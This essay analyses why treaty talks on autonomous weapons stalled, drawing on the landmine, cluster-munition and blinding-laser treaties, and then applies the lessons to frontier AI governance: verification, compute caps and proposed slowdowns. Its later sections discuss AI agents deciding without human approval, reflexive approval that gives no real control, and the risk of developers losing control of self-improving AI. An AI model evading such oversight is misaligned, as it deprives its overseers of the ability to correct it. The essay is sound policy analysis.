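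Governments also kept the ban on blinding lasers narrow. France and Germany wanted to prohibit deliberate blinding as a method of war, but the United States and Britain would accept only a ban on weapons designed to blind people permanently. Armies could therefore keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs, even though these can blind someone by accident. The weapons they gave up had little practical use, because soldiers within range of a blinding laser could usually be shot instead.

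Nobody has found a similar concession for autonomous weapons. China's list of "unacceptable" weapons comes closest, but it is so narrow that giving up those weapons would protect hardly anyone. A broader ban would take away weapons that armies facing radio jamming increasingly want.

### Landmines, and the states that changed their minds

Landmines were harder to ban because armies had used them for decades and saw them as a cheap way to protect borders and bases. The review conference that banned blinding lasers agreed only to restrict mines. Canada responded by inviting governments that wanted a full ban to negotiate elsewhere. Only states that supported this aim had full voting rights, and they could decide by a two-thirds majority if they could not reach consensus. The talks took fourteen months. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed the resulting treaty in Ottawa, according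 to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

The negotiators of the landmine ban could easily define an anti-personnel mine as a weapon that explodes because a person approaches or touches it. Such a mine is a crude autonomous weapon, since no soldier chooses the victim, and the ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons using almost the same test. Mines are also easy to recognise once found, and field hospitals could count and photograph the people mines had maimed.

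The treaty's parties have destroyed more than 53 million mines, according to *Convention President on Announcement of Potential Production and Deployment of Anti-Personnel Mines*, a press release from the treaty's secretariat, the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit. The treaty may also have influenced countries outside it. The United States refused to join, arguing that it needed mines on the Korean peninsula, but mostly acted as if it had joined for a quarter of a century. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that the United States produced no new mines, used banned ones only in an isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it supplied Ukraine in 2024.

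This restraint has since weakened. On 2 December 2025, Hegseth removed the geographical limits on American use of mines and left decisions about using some of the banned types to combatant commanders. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty on 27 December, according to MAG, a mine-clearance charity. Finland followed in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia never signed the treaty, and neither did China, India or Pakistan, according to Ukrinform's *Finland officially withdraws from Ottawa landmine treaty*. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again.

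The treaty does not let a country withdraw while it is at war, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was "suspending" the treaty instead. The other parties replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. Mines and explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people that year, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

The treaty had 166 parties before the withdrawals, so losing five has not destroyed it. But those five are among the members with the most reason to fear a Russian attack. They had accepted the ban in the belief that they could defend themselves without mines, and they left when they no longer thought so.

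### Two attempts to deal with cluster munitions

A cluster munition scatters smaller bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later. After the CCW's 2006 review conference failed to start negotiations on them, Norway set up separate talks in Oslo. According to Article 36's *Cluster munitions and the CCW*, the United States responded in 2007 by reversing its position and asking for a mandate to negotiate in the CCW. It had found that refusing to negotiate there would not stop other governments from joining the Oslo talks.

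Norway's group finished first, in 2008, with a treaty banning cluster munitions. The treaty had 112 parties by September 2026, and Human Rights Watch (2026) reports no confirmed use of the weapons by any of them since its adoption. Lithuania is the only state to have left. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, which are not parties, all used cluster munitions in the year to mid-2026. The weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025.

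Meanwhile, the CCW talks continued until they collapsed at the review conference of November 2011. The draft protocol would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and restricted newer ones, giving countries up to twelve more years to bring their weapons up to standard. The United States backed it strongly and said the ban on older weapons alone would cover more than two million of its own. China, India, Israel, Russia and South Korea gave it at least tacit support, according to Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails*. Pakistan, which made cluster bombs, called the 1980 cut-off arbitrary and discriminatory.

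More than fifty of the convention's 114 parties opposed the draft on the last day, most prominently members of the 2008 treaty. Austria's Alexander Kmentt said adopting it would mean giving a "seal of approval for continued use" of weapons they had already banned. They also doubted that scrapping old munitions would save many lives, since armies were unlikely to use them anyway. Norway complained that the chair had ignored its objections for years.

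In 2011, Austria and Mexico, two of the states now frustrated by the veto in Geneva, helped to block a binding agreement that most major producers could accept. They thought the agreement would do more harm than good.

The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions also has an exception relevant to autonomous weapons. It allows munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. American officials mentioned two such shells in 2011, the German SMArt 155 and the French and Swedish BONUS. They work like the anti-tank shell that GGE delegates discussed in 2018, whose submunitions search a small area for a vehicle after the gunners have fired. The negotiators in 2008 regarded a weapon that finds its own target as safer than one that scatters bombs blindly. States negotiating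 a treaty on autonomous weapons would have to decide when such a weapon is still safer.

### The veto and the reasons for using it

The most obvious explanation for the stalemate is the practice of deciding by consensus, which lets a handful of governments outweigh all the others. It explains why "negotiate" became "elaborate." Without it, the parties would probably have begun negotiating a protocol in November 2026, when a clear majority supported Schialer's plan.

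But states also adopted the laser protocol and the 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war by consensus. The consensus practice allows a government to block an agreement it dislikes enough, but it does not explain why the government objects. It also does not explain why supporters of a treaty have stayed in Geneva. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* observes that campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed review conference, whereas the campaign on autonomous weapons had already spent two conference cycles there; that campaign has now spent another five years there.

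Expected military advantage better explains which states object. The United States, Russia and Israel oppose a treaty, and each has an advanced weapons programme or is using such technology in war. The explanation also fits the three precedents. The main powers gave up blinding lasers, which were of little use to them, but kept landmines and cluster munitions, which they valued. It also fits the recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty, because five governments had changed their view of the weapon's value even though the weapon itself was the same.

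Pakistan looks like an exception. It has a large army, never signed the landmine treaty and defended its cluster munitions in 2011, yet it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013, despite any doubts about the New York consultations. The likely reason is that its main rival, India, has more money and a bigger technology industry, so a ban would spare Pakistan an arms race it would probably lose. On this view, a government considers whether it would gain more from a weapon than its enemies would, so Pakistan and the United States can reach opposite conclusions.

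The American vote at the General Assembly changed between 2023 and 2025, after a new administration took office. The consensus practice had not changed and drones were no easier to inspect, so neither explains the shift. Military advantage is therefore partly a political judgement, and a different president may judge it differently. Such a change has helped a treaty before, when the Clinton administration gave up blinding lasers after two decades of American resistance.

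Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that advantage alone also fails to explain why rivals do not limit weapons that leave all of them worse off. Two states that both fear an expensive and unstable arms race ought to prefer a mutual limit, even if each would like to be the only one with the weapon. What each could find out about the other helps explain why they often fail to agree on one.

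### Checking whether a person was in control

A promise to keep humans in control of weapons is hard to verify. Suppose two countries agree that a person will approve every target their attack drones strike. An inspector who examines a drone's camera, warhead and processor cannot tell whether it needs approval, because that depends on its software, which an army could replace after the inspector leaves. Watching an attack does not settle the matter either, since a strike looks the same whether a person or a program selected the target.

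A promise of meaningful control would be harder still to check, because it depends on what the operator knew and how long they had to think. An army could keep sealed records of every approval and open them to investigators after a disputed strike. The June 2026 draft included a call for traceability, a step toward such records, but delegates cut the term in September. An army that kept these records could still cheat by forging them or leaving out an attack.

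A rule against six-hour searches over towns would be easier to check than a rule about the quality of a commander's judgment. The size of a battery or fuel tank limits how long a munition can search, and an inspector can measure it without reading any code. However, a munition might also need a large tank just to reach a distant target.

Vaynman and Volpe compare technologies by how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses, and by how widely armies and the economy use them. Long-range missiles are fairly easy to distinguish and have few uses, so states have managed to limit them. Of the twenty-four technologies in their data, almost all that were both hard to distinguish and widely used escaped arms control. They call this combination a "dead zone" and place drones and cyber weapons in it. A requirement for human control adds a further difficulty, since an inspector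 may have to distinguish two military drones of the same model, one under human control and one not.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why more intrusive inspection often makes agreement harder. An agreement has to be transparent enough that each side would probably catch the other cheating, but secure enough that inspectors don't learn how to defeat the country they are inspecting. If monitoring good enough to catch cheats also reveals too many secrets, no agreement can meet both requirements.

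Their clearest example is Iraq after the Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use the inspectors' findings to overthrow it. The lack of access made the United States suspicious, and the two countries went to war in 2003 over weapons that did not exist.

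The logic is easier to see with numbers. The ones below are invented and serve only as an illustration. Two rival states agree to keep a human approval step in their drones, with these payoffs:

- If both keep the step, each gets 10 points.
- If both drop it, each gets 4, because they pay for an arms race and run a higher risk of accidents.
- If one drops it secretly and escapes detection, it gets 16 and the other gets 0.
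- If one drops it and is caught, the other drops it too, and each gets 4.

In this example, cheating is worth 16 to a state if it goes undetected and 4 if it is caught, while restraint is worth 10. If *p* is the chance of catching a violation, a state that cheats can expect 16 × (1 − *p*) + 4 × *p*, or 16 − 12*p*. Restraint is at least as good as cheating when *p* is at least 50 per cent.

Now suppose that satellites and spies catch only 20 per cent of violations. Inspections would catch more, but inspectors would also see how the drones recognise targets and resist jamming. A state could leave the agreement and use this knowledge against its rival. Assume that leaving is worth 4 points without inspections, the same as an open race. It is worth 5 points more for every 20 percentage points that inspections add to the chance of detection.

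| Chance of detection | Keeping the agreement | Cheating secretly | Walking out and using the secrets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no inspections) | 10 | 13.6 | 4 | Cheating pays |
| 40% | 10 | 11.2 | 9 | Cheating pays |
| 60% | 10 | 8.8 | 14 | Walking out pays |

No level of inspection makes this agreement work, because cheating is worthwhile until the chance of detection reaches 50 per cent, and walking out is worthwhile once that chance exceeds 44 per cent.

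But both states would comply with a treaty on battleships if spies and satellites could catch 90 per cent of violations without inspections, because cheating would then be worth only 5.2 points. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern between the two world wars, when the great powers limited the construction of large warships, which spies could monitor, but failed to limit armies and air forces.

In the same example, a state that expects to win an open race might value it at 12 points instead of 4. Even certain detection would not deter that state from cheating, because it gets 12 points if caught and only 10 if it keeps the agreement. But the two states together get 20 points from the agreement and 16 from the race, so a concession worth 3 points from its rival would leave both better off than racing. Coe and Vaynman's model allows for such bargains, and they conclude that the two sides could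 always find one if inspections revealed no secrets. The Geneva mandates cover only the weapons themselves, which leaves treaty supporters with little to offer the United States in return for restraint.

The difficulty of verifying compliance is a good explanation for why rivals would not trust a treaty, but a less convincing one for why they refuse to write it. The laser protocol has no inspections, and much of the law of war works without them, because an army's duty to spare civilians does not depend on whether the enemy spares them too. The United States has offered a non-binding document on autonomous weapons whose promises would be just as hard to check. Verification probably matters most to governments that see a treaty as arms control, where each side gives something up in return for the other doing the same. Governments that see it as a rule about how to treat civilians have less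 reason to wait for proof that their enemies are complying.

### Definitions and public pressure

For years, states could not define an autonomous weapon. Negotiators of earlier treaties could define a weapon by its trigger, its bomblets or the injury it was designed to cause. Autonomy is harder to define because it is a function that an army can add to almost any weapon and switch on or off. The lack of a definition helps to explain the slow progress up to 2023, and it gave sceptical governments a respectable reason to delay.

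The lack of an agreed description of autonomous weapons no longer explains much of the current stalemate. The GGE agreed on one in September 2026, with Russia and the United States present. Two months later, Russia still refused to negotiate and the United States still refused a protocol. The description has serious gaps, but a government that wanted a treaty could have asked negotiators to close them.

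Public opinion broadly favours a treaty. Løvold cites a survey published in October 2026 in which 94 per cent of British respondents supported an international treaty to control AI weapons, with similar results in France and Germany. The survey was published by the Future of Life Institute, which wants such a treaty, and few people will oppose "control" in a survey question. But earlier Ipsos polling across 28 countries also found broad opposition to fully autonomous weapons.

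These polls measure what people prefer but not how much they care. No government is likely to lose an election over the GGE's mandate. The landmine campaign had the support of more than a thousand organisations, photographs of children who had lost legs, and Princess Diana's visits to minefields. Autonomous weapons cause the same injuries as other drones, so a victim's relatives may never find out which kind was used.

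Campaigners made a treaty harder to achieve by borrowing so much from the landmine campaign. They asked for a ban on a type of weapon and argued that machines could not distinguish soldiers from civilians. That was a strong argument against landmines, which will never be able to make the distinction, but software might improve. The phrase "killer robots" attracted attention, but it also made the subject sound like science fiction and helped opponents to call the talks premature. Appeals to human dignity and demands for human control are stronger arguments because neither depends on how well the software works, and the campaign has moved toward both over the years. Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink*, considers a binding duty of human control hard to achieve in the CCW but still feasible.

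Public pressure works best on democracies that care somewhat about their reputation, so a better campaign would have had little effect on Russia. The governments most open to such pressure, such as Austria's and Ireland's, already support a treaty. Pressure may matter more for countries like Australia, Britain and Japan, which worked with the United States on its draft articles but did not join it in voting no in New York. The laser protocol passed with very little public pressure because armies had so little to lose. Weak pressure is therefore an obstacle mainly when a weapon is useful, and this explanation complements the one based on military advantage.

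If states object mainly to keep an advantage, further drafting in Geneva is unlikely to remove their objections by 2028. Austria warned the other parties in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, that another deliberative mandate would not solve any of the outstanding issues, but it then had to accept something close to one.

### Routes around the veto

Willing states have at least three options. One is Article 8 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), which lets any party propose a new protocol at any time. The UN Secretary-General then asks all the parties whether to hold a conference on it. If a majority agrees, he must convene one promptly and invite every state, including those outside the convention.

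With 128 parties, a majority is 65. By September 2026, 70 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE chair's text, so supporters appear to have a majority. But the proposal would fail if six of them defected, and agreeing to negotiate within the GGE is easier than bypassing Russia and the United States to do so.

It is also unclear whether the conference would need consensus to adopt a protocol. Article 8 doesn't mention consensus, but it requires states to adopt a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention". States adopted the convention without a vote in 1980, so opponents would argue that a new protocol needs consensus too. Supporters could reply that consensus is only a custom and that the conference may set its own rules. They would have to win that argument before they could discuss any weapons, and Russia has prolonged procedural disputes before. Even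 if they won, a CCW protocol would not cover police drones.

The second option is a mandate from the General Assembly, which could convene negotiations by majority vote. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. In 2016 the Assembly voted to start negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and 122 states adopted it the following July, though no country with nuclear weapons has joined.

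The 163 votes for the October 2026 resolution are a poor guide to how such a vote would go, because it called for negotiations within the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' count of countries that have expressed support for a binding instrument may be a better guide. That count had reached 130 by August 2026, higher than the campaign's figure of 98 at the review conference, probably because it includes countries outside the CCW. But only 96 states came to the New York consultations, and attending those required much less of them than negotiating a treaty would.

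The third option is to negotiate a separate treaty, as the Ottawa and Oslo processes did. The organisers could limit voting to states that share their aim, allow majority decisions, and include policing from the start. They would need a government willing to host the talks, pay for much of the work and accept some anger from its allies. Canada did this for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions. Austria is the obvious candidate now, but it would need more support from other European states than it has usually had. Stop Killer Robots has told states that the choice of forum matters less than getting started.

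### A treaty without Russia and the United States

Both sides of this dispute can find support in the earlier treaties. Members have kept their promises remarkably well, at least until war threatened them, and the United States largely followed the landmine ban for years without joining it. Norway's talks also pushed the United States to ask for negotiations it had been refusing. A credible plan for separate talks on autonomous weapons might have a similar effect, but nobody has yet presented one.

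Sceptics can point out that countries outside the cluster munitions treaty have used the weapons repeatedly in recent wars, and that Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the landmine treaty. Those five might well have stayed if Russia had joined and complied. A ban among countries that were never likely to fight each other does little for a member with a hostile neighbour outside the treaty, and the pressure to leave will be greatest when the rules are most needed. The CCW is somewhat harder to leave, since withdrawal takes a year and a country at war remains bound until the conflict ends.

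Having a separate treaty can also make its supporters less willing to compromise. In 2011, supporters of the cluster munitions ban, who already had their own treaty, refused to accept a weaker one that would have bound the main producers. Members of a strong treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States and Russia could likewise find it harder to accept a modest protocol that included them. Whether that would be a loss depends on what the protocol contained. If it merely restated the law of war, little would be lost. A firm limit on how long weapons could search for targets over towns would be much more valuable, even with generous exceptions, if the largest armies observed it.

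The landmine and cluster munitions treaties also had the advantage that use of the weapons can be exposed, and their influence on states that have not joined depends on this. Journalists and investigators can photograph a mine or an unexploded bomblet and work out who used it. A treaty on autonomous weapons would lack this advantage because a government accused of letting a drone choose its own target could say that a pilot had approved the strike, and outsiders would have trouble proving otherwise. States that go ahead with a treaty without the main military powers would therefore do well to choose rules whose violation leaves visible evidence. One such rule is a ban on selling munitions that can search for targets for hours, because sales would leave contracts, deliveries and test flights for others to find.

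## What the talks suggest for rules on AI autonomy in general

Negotiators in Geneva have spent twelve years discussing how far a machine may act before a person has to decide again, and the same question arises outside war. An AI company can tell a group of AI agents on Friday evening to improve its next model, then look at the result on Monday. By then the agents may have chosen between designs hundreds of times without asking anyone. The researcher who started them is in much the same position as a colonel who sends a munition over a town for six hours, because both chose a task and some limits but could not know which decisions would come up. No treaty settles how many of those decisions a person has to make.

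### Who draws the comparison

Some writers treat the weapons talks as a forecast for other AI rules. Seven months before the review conference, Fabio Lauria predicted in *The Treaty That Explains Everything* (2026) that a treaty would fail, and that the same mechanism would block every other international rule on AI for the next ten years. Lauria founded Electe, the company that published the newsletter and sells AI data analysis. He argued that dominant powers resist limits on a technology they lead, so international bodies produce principles, while the rules that matter come from national law, government procurement and deals between allies.

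Lauria's forecast for November was correct, though it was an easy one to make. Later events weakened part of the explanation, that states could not regulate without a shared definition. The GGE agreed on a description in September, and the parties still refused to negotiate. Lauria also blamed the veto in Geneva, but rules on civilian AI do not all have to pass through a single forum where any state can block them.

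The Future of Life Institute's *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* made a more hopeful comparison while a treaty still seemed within reach. It called the governance of autonomous weapons "a dry-run, and precedent" for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Both involve races between rivals, secrecy, and systems whose behaviour is hard to predict. Early versions of both are dangerous because they are incompetent, and later ones because they are competent. The institute thought weapons offered the easiest chance of success, since most AI researchers opposed an arms race and few interest groups wanted one.

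Autonomous weapons were probably not an easy case for regulation, because armies wanted them more with every year of the talks. If they had been, the failure of the talks would make agreement on harder cases look very unlikely. A government may refuse to give up drones it needs in a war and still accept limits on an AI system it fears.

AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, raises the possibility of a treaty without verification. Major powers blocked a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. If the same happens with military AI, states will sign the treaty, report voluntarily and declare themselves compliant.

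Other scholars distrust this way of reasoning. In a book that Chesterman (2026) reviews in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas complains that responses to AI often rest on "shallow analogies to past technologies or legacy institutions". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists civil aviation, climate science and particle physics among the other fields in which researchers have looked for models for governing AI. The choice of analogy matters because someone who starts from aviation, where most countries follow common safety rules, will be more optimistic about rules for AI than someone who starts from the Geneva talks.

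Chatham House, a British think tank, considers binding international rules on AI unlikely for reasons that have little to do with weapons, so the case for pessimism does not depend on the comparison with the CCW talks. The United States can regulate its own companies, so it gains little by letting other countries do it. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or to how it trained them.

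### Agreements on military and nuclear AI

Governments have also tried to agree on AI in war more broadly, including its use with nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, calls the two presidents' exchanges on AI perhaps the most significant of the Biden administration's efforts at cooperation.

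The statement did not provide for inspections or define control. Neither government had shown any wish to let software launch a missile, so they gave up very little by promising not to, much as with the ban on blinding lasers. The promise did not cover software that detects an attack or advises a president who has a few minutes to respond, so a president could order a launch because of a false alarm without breaking it, having made the decision personally.

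The United States did not support even this principle for long. On 6 November 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee approved a resolution urging nuclear-armed states to ensure that humans have ultimate control over nuclear weapons. Klare reports a vote of 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the United States voted no. The same day, 166 states voted for the broader resolution on military AI. It probably won more votes largely because it called mainly for discussion, including a three-day meeting, while the nuclear resolution asked particular governments to act.

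The full Assembly adopted the broader resolution that December by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. China neither opposed it nor abstained, according to Bruun and colleagues, although it abstained from the vote on autonomous weapons the same day. Discussion of military AI in general is still at an early stage. Only 31 member states sent the Secretary-General their views on it for a report published in 2025, whereas 73 had sent views on autonomous weapons a year earlier, after a decade of talks.

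The United States had tried voluntary rules before that. In its 2023 political declaration on military AI, it asked governments to review such systems for legality, train the people who use them, and be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early version also mentioned human control over nuclear weapons, but the final text omitted it. China and Russia never endorsed the declaration. Kraus lists it among the projects that seem to have fizzled, or at least lost priority, under President Trump.

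Support for a series of summits on responsible military AI shrank as well. The United States and China both endorsed the text of the first, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the second, in Seoul in 2024, and neither country backed the third, in Spain in February 2026. None of these texts was binding, so fear of binding law cannot be the whole reason the two governments have held back.

Governments have left defence out of the binding laws they have passed on AI. The EU AI Act exempts systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes national defence. The United States signed it that month, after seeking exemptions for private companies.

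The EU act does require human oversight of high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, avoid trusting them too much, and stop them. The EU took about three years to turn the proposal into law. It had some advantages over the Geneva talks, because it can legislate by majority and has few leading AI companies to protect. Still, the act shows that a legislature can write a usable rule on human oversight when no major power sees the systems involved as a source of strategic advantage.

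The UN also separates military from civilian AI. Its new scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance cover only non-military uses. The Future of Life Institute warned that such a division makes agreement easier but avoids the conflicts over national power that would matter most in a race for AGI. The division is also hard to maintain, because a company can sell the same model to a hospital and an air force.

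### A limit written into a contract

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department disagreed over licence terms that barred the use of a model of this kind for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the model for all lawful purposes. It said it had no interest in either forbidden use but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions.

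In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to change the terms. He accepted autonomous weapons in principle and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence. But he objected that current models were not reliable enough to run them, and offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability. The supply-chain designation, meant to keep Anthropic's products out of defence work, followed the next day. Anthropic challenged it in court, but a judge could rule only on how the Pentagon had treated a supplier, not on how much human control a weapon needs.

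The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic resembled the one in Geneva. The Pentagon held that existing law and policy were enough, and Anthropic wanted a specific limit in writing. They may have agreed about which weapons to field that year, but they disagreed about who could change that decision later.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, reached as the dispute came to a head, has a softer clause. OpenAI says its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or departmental policy requires human control, and that later policy changes would not loosen the contract. But the policy in force at the time required only "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the clause fixes a standard that has no minimum and is nearly as circular as the GGE's rule against using weapons that cannot be used lawfully.

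A company can set a limit by contract faster than governments can agree on a treaty. Anthropic set its limit without asking 128 governments, and it could refuse to supply a customer that wouldn't accept it. However, a company may see little of what an army does with its model on a classified network, and the army can buy from a competitor. Anthropic's limit might have lasted if every leading company had insisted on it. Because a rival was ready to accept weaker terms, Anthropic could keep its own product out of autonomous weapons but couldn't stop the Pentagon from building them.

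### What carries over from weapons

Rivalry between states is the most obvious similarity between the weapons talks and the debate over AI in general. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson warned about China when he rejected a moratorium on AI development in September 2026. Advocates of slower progress make the same argument. Amodei, for example, calls a pause undesirable partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A government that believes this will judge any limit on AI by its effect on the country's lead.

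The vocabulary is just as open to interpretation. If a treaty required "meaningful human control" over AI research, the company whose agents worked from Friday to Monday could say that its researcher had set the goal, capped the budget and read the results. It could also count the months of testing before the run, much as governments in Geneva counted design and training as "human-machine interaction". A stricter regulator might want a person to approve every change to the model. The researcher might then get several hundred requests in a weekend and approve them all by reflex, which would satisfy the regulator without adding any real control.

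An inspector would have as much trouble checking whether the agents stop and ask as checking whether a person approves a drone's targets.

The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that norms about weapons come from practice as well as negotiation. As armies develop and use a weapon in a certain way, that way comes to seem appropriate, and diplomats later have to start from it. Navies had accepted a few seconds of human supervision over Phalanx for decades before anyone in Geneva discussed human control. Chesterman notes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathise with its defence against Russia. Those governments will find it awkward to call the same practice unlawful when an enemy adopts it.

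AI companies are forming habits about civilian agents in a similar way. If customers get used to agents that ask for approval once a day, a law requiring hourly approval will look like a nuisance, whatever the reasons for it. This may be the most worrying similarity, because it could weaken human control even if no government vetoed anything.

### What is different about frontier AI

Companies train their most powerful models at large computing sites, which are much easier to find than an approval step in a drone's software. One proposed American threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, and the largest training runs need considerably more. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach that threshold, in a building whose power lines and cooling equipment are hard to hide.

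A limit on training would therefore resemble the limits on warships between the world wars, which rivals could check from a distance. But as chips improve, the site would become harder to find. If the next chips were four times as fast, 2,500 of them could do the same work in the same 29 days.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines a treaty based on such a cap. The treaty would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would still improve models below the limit. Finke reviewed several earlier treaties, including ones on nuclear weapons, warships and the ozone layer, and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole agreement. Finke recommends a fixed period in which a new organisation works out when the parties can safely relax the limit, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest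 construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the notice period would give the remaining members a chance to respond.

A cap on training regulates how companies make a model, so it doesn't ensure human control over what the model does afterwards. Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. A company could obey the cap and still let its agents work all weekend without human approval.

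| Possible rule | What outsiders could check | Nearest case among weapons |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every important action | Almost nothing without access to software and records | Approval of each target |
| A cap on the computing used in training | Large sites and their power use, with gaps | Warship limits between the wars |
| A waiting period before a new model helps to build the next | Little from outside, more with evaluators inside the company | A limit on how long a munition may search |
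| No nuclear launch decided by AI | Almost nothing, but governments have little wish to break the rule | The ban on blinding lasers |

A few companies lead frontier AI development, and Chatham House describes them as overwhelmingly concentrated in the United States and China. An agreement could thus start with two governments instead of 128. But willing states could achieve less by going ahead alone. Members of the landmine and cluster munitions treaties gave up weapons that they owned or might have bought, whereas a frontier AI treaty without those two countries would restrict hardly any of the leading companies.

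The danger may also fall on the developer. A drone that picks the wrong target usually kills people near the battlefield, far from the government that ordered it. Finke assumes the important risks from AI threaten all of humanity, including the countries that build it. A state that expects to win a race has good reason to reject limits, but winning is worth less if the winner may lose control of what it has built.

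That only changes policy if leaders believe it. Finke argues that states accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency because they were convinced that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban Missile Crisis ending in nuclear war at a third or more. By contrast, *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while President Xi has stressed that AI must develop under human control.

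The US and Chinese presidents still reached an agreement on AI in September 2026. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments announcing a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They planned another exchange for November, but it is unclear whether it took place. The agreement sets no limits on AI, but a working channel would help if an AI system in one country began to cause damage in the other.

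Chesterman and Chatham House both expect stronger action only after a crisis. Chesterman points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency followed the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Chesterman cites the Montreal Protocol as one exception, since governments agreed fairly quickly to protect the ozone layer. But AI lacks the scientific consensus that helped governments reach that agreement.

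### Developers who ask for rules

Some of the people who build frontier AI want governments to be able to restrain it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress until people could no longer understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

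They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for a slowdown, but they did not ask for an immediate one. Developing the tools first is sensible. States in Geneva did nearly the reverse, arguing for years about the wording of human control and giving much less attention to how anyone would check it.

Two months later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. On 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised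 its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The fullest proposal appeared at the end of November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined American legislation with five elements:

- Companies assess the risks of their models.
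- Outsiders test and audit them.
- Evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
- A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without restraint.
- The government can slow the frontier, including by blocking risky training.

The speed limit would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger new model helps build the next one. This rule on autonomy is more definite than anything states have agreed in Geneva. The company in the earlier example could still let its existing agents work over the weekend, but it could not hand the job to a far more capable successor as soon as that model finished training. Evaluators inside the company could check whether it had waited, which would not be possible by satellite.

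The same evaluators would learn a lot about how the company builds its models. An American company may accept that from an American evaluator, but the United States and China are unlikely to accept it from each other, for the same reasons that intrusive arms inspections are rare. Amodei's international proposals are therefore less substantial. Under the September plan, the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. A Chinese negotiator might well ask what China would get in return.

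Critics at home included Johnson, who said that companies were responsible for making AI safe. Another was David Sacks, who shaped the Trump administration's hands-off policy. In September he told Amodei to go ahead and slow down, since Anthropic and its peers were the ones at the frontier. Sacks's reply is weak because the employees had explained two months earlier why no company wants to slow down alone.

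Sacks has a stronger objection to a draft bill written by Anthropic, which used a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes the warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Cheaper chips make that plausible. In Geneva, India and Japan had a similar worry about loose definitions. Congress could address Sacks's objection by raising the threshold regularly, which is much easier than agreeing on what "meaningful" human control means.

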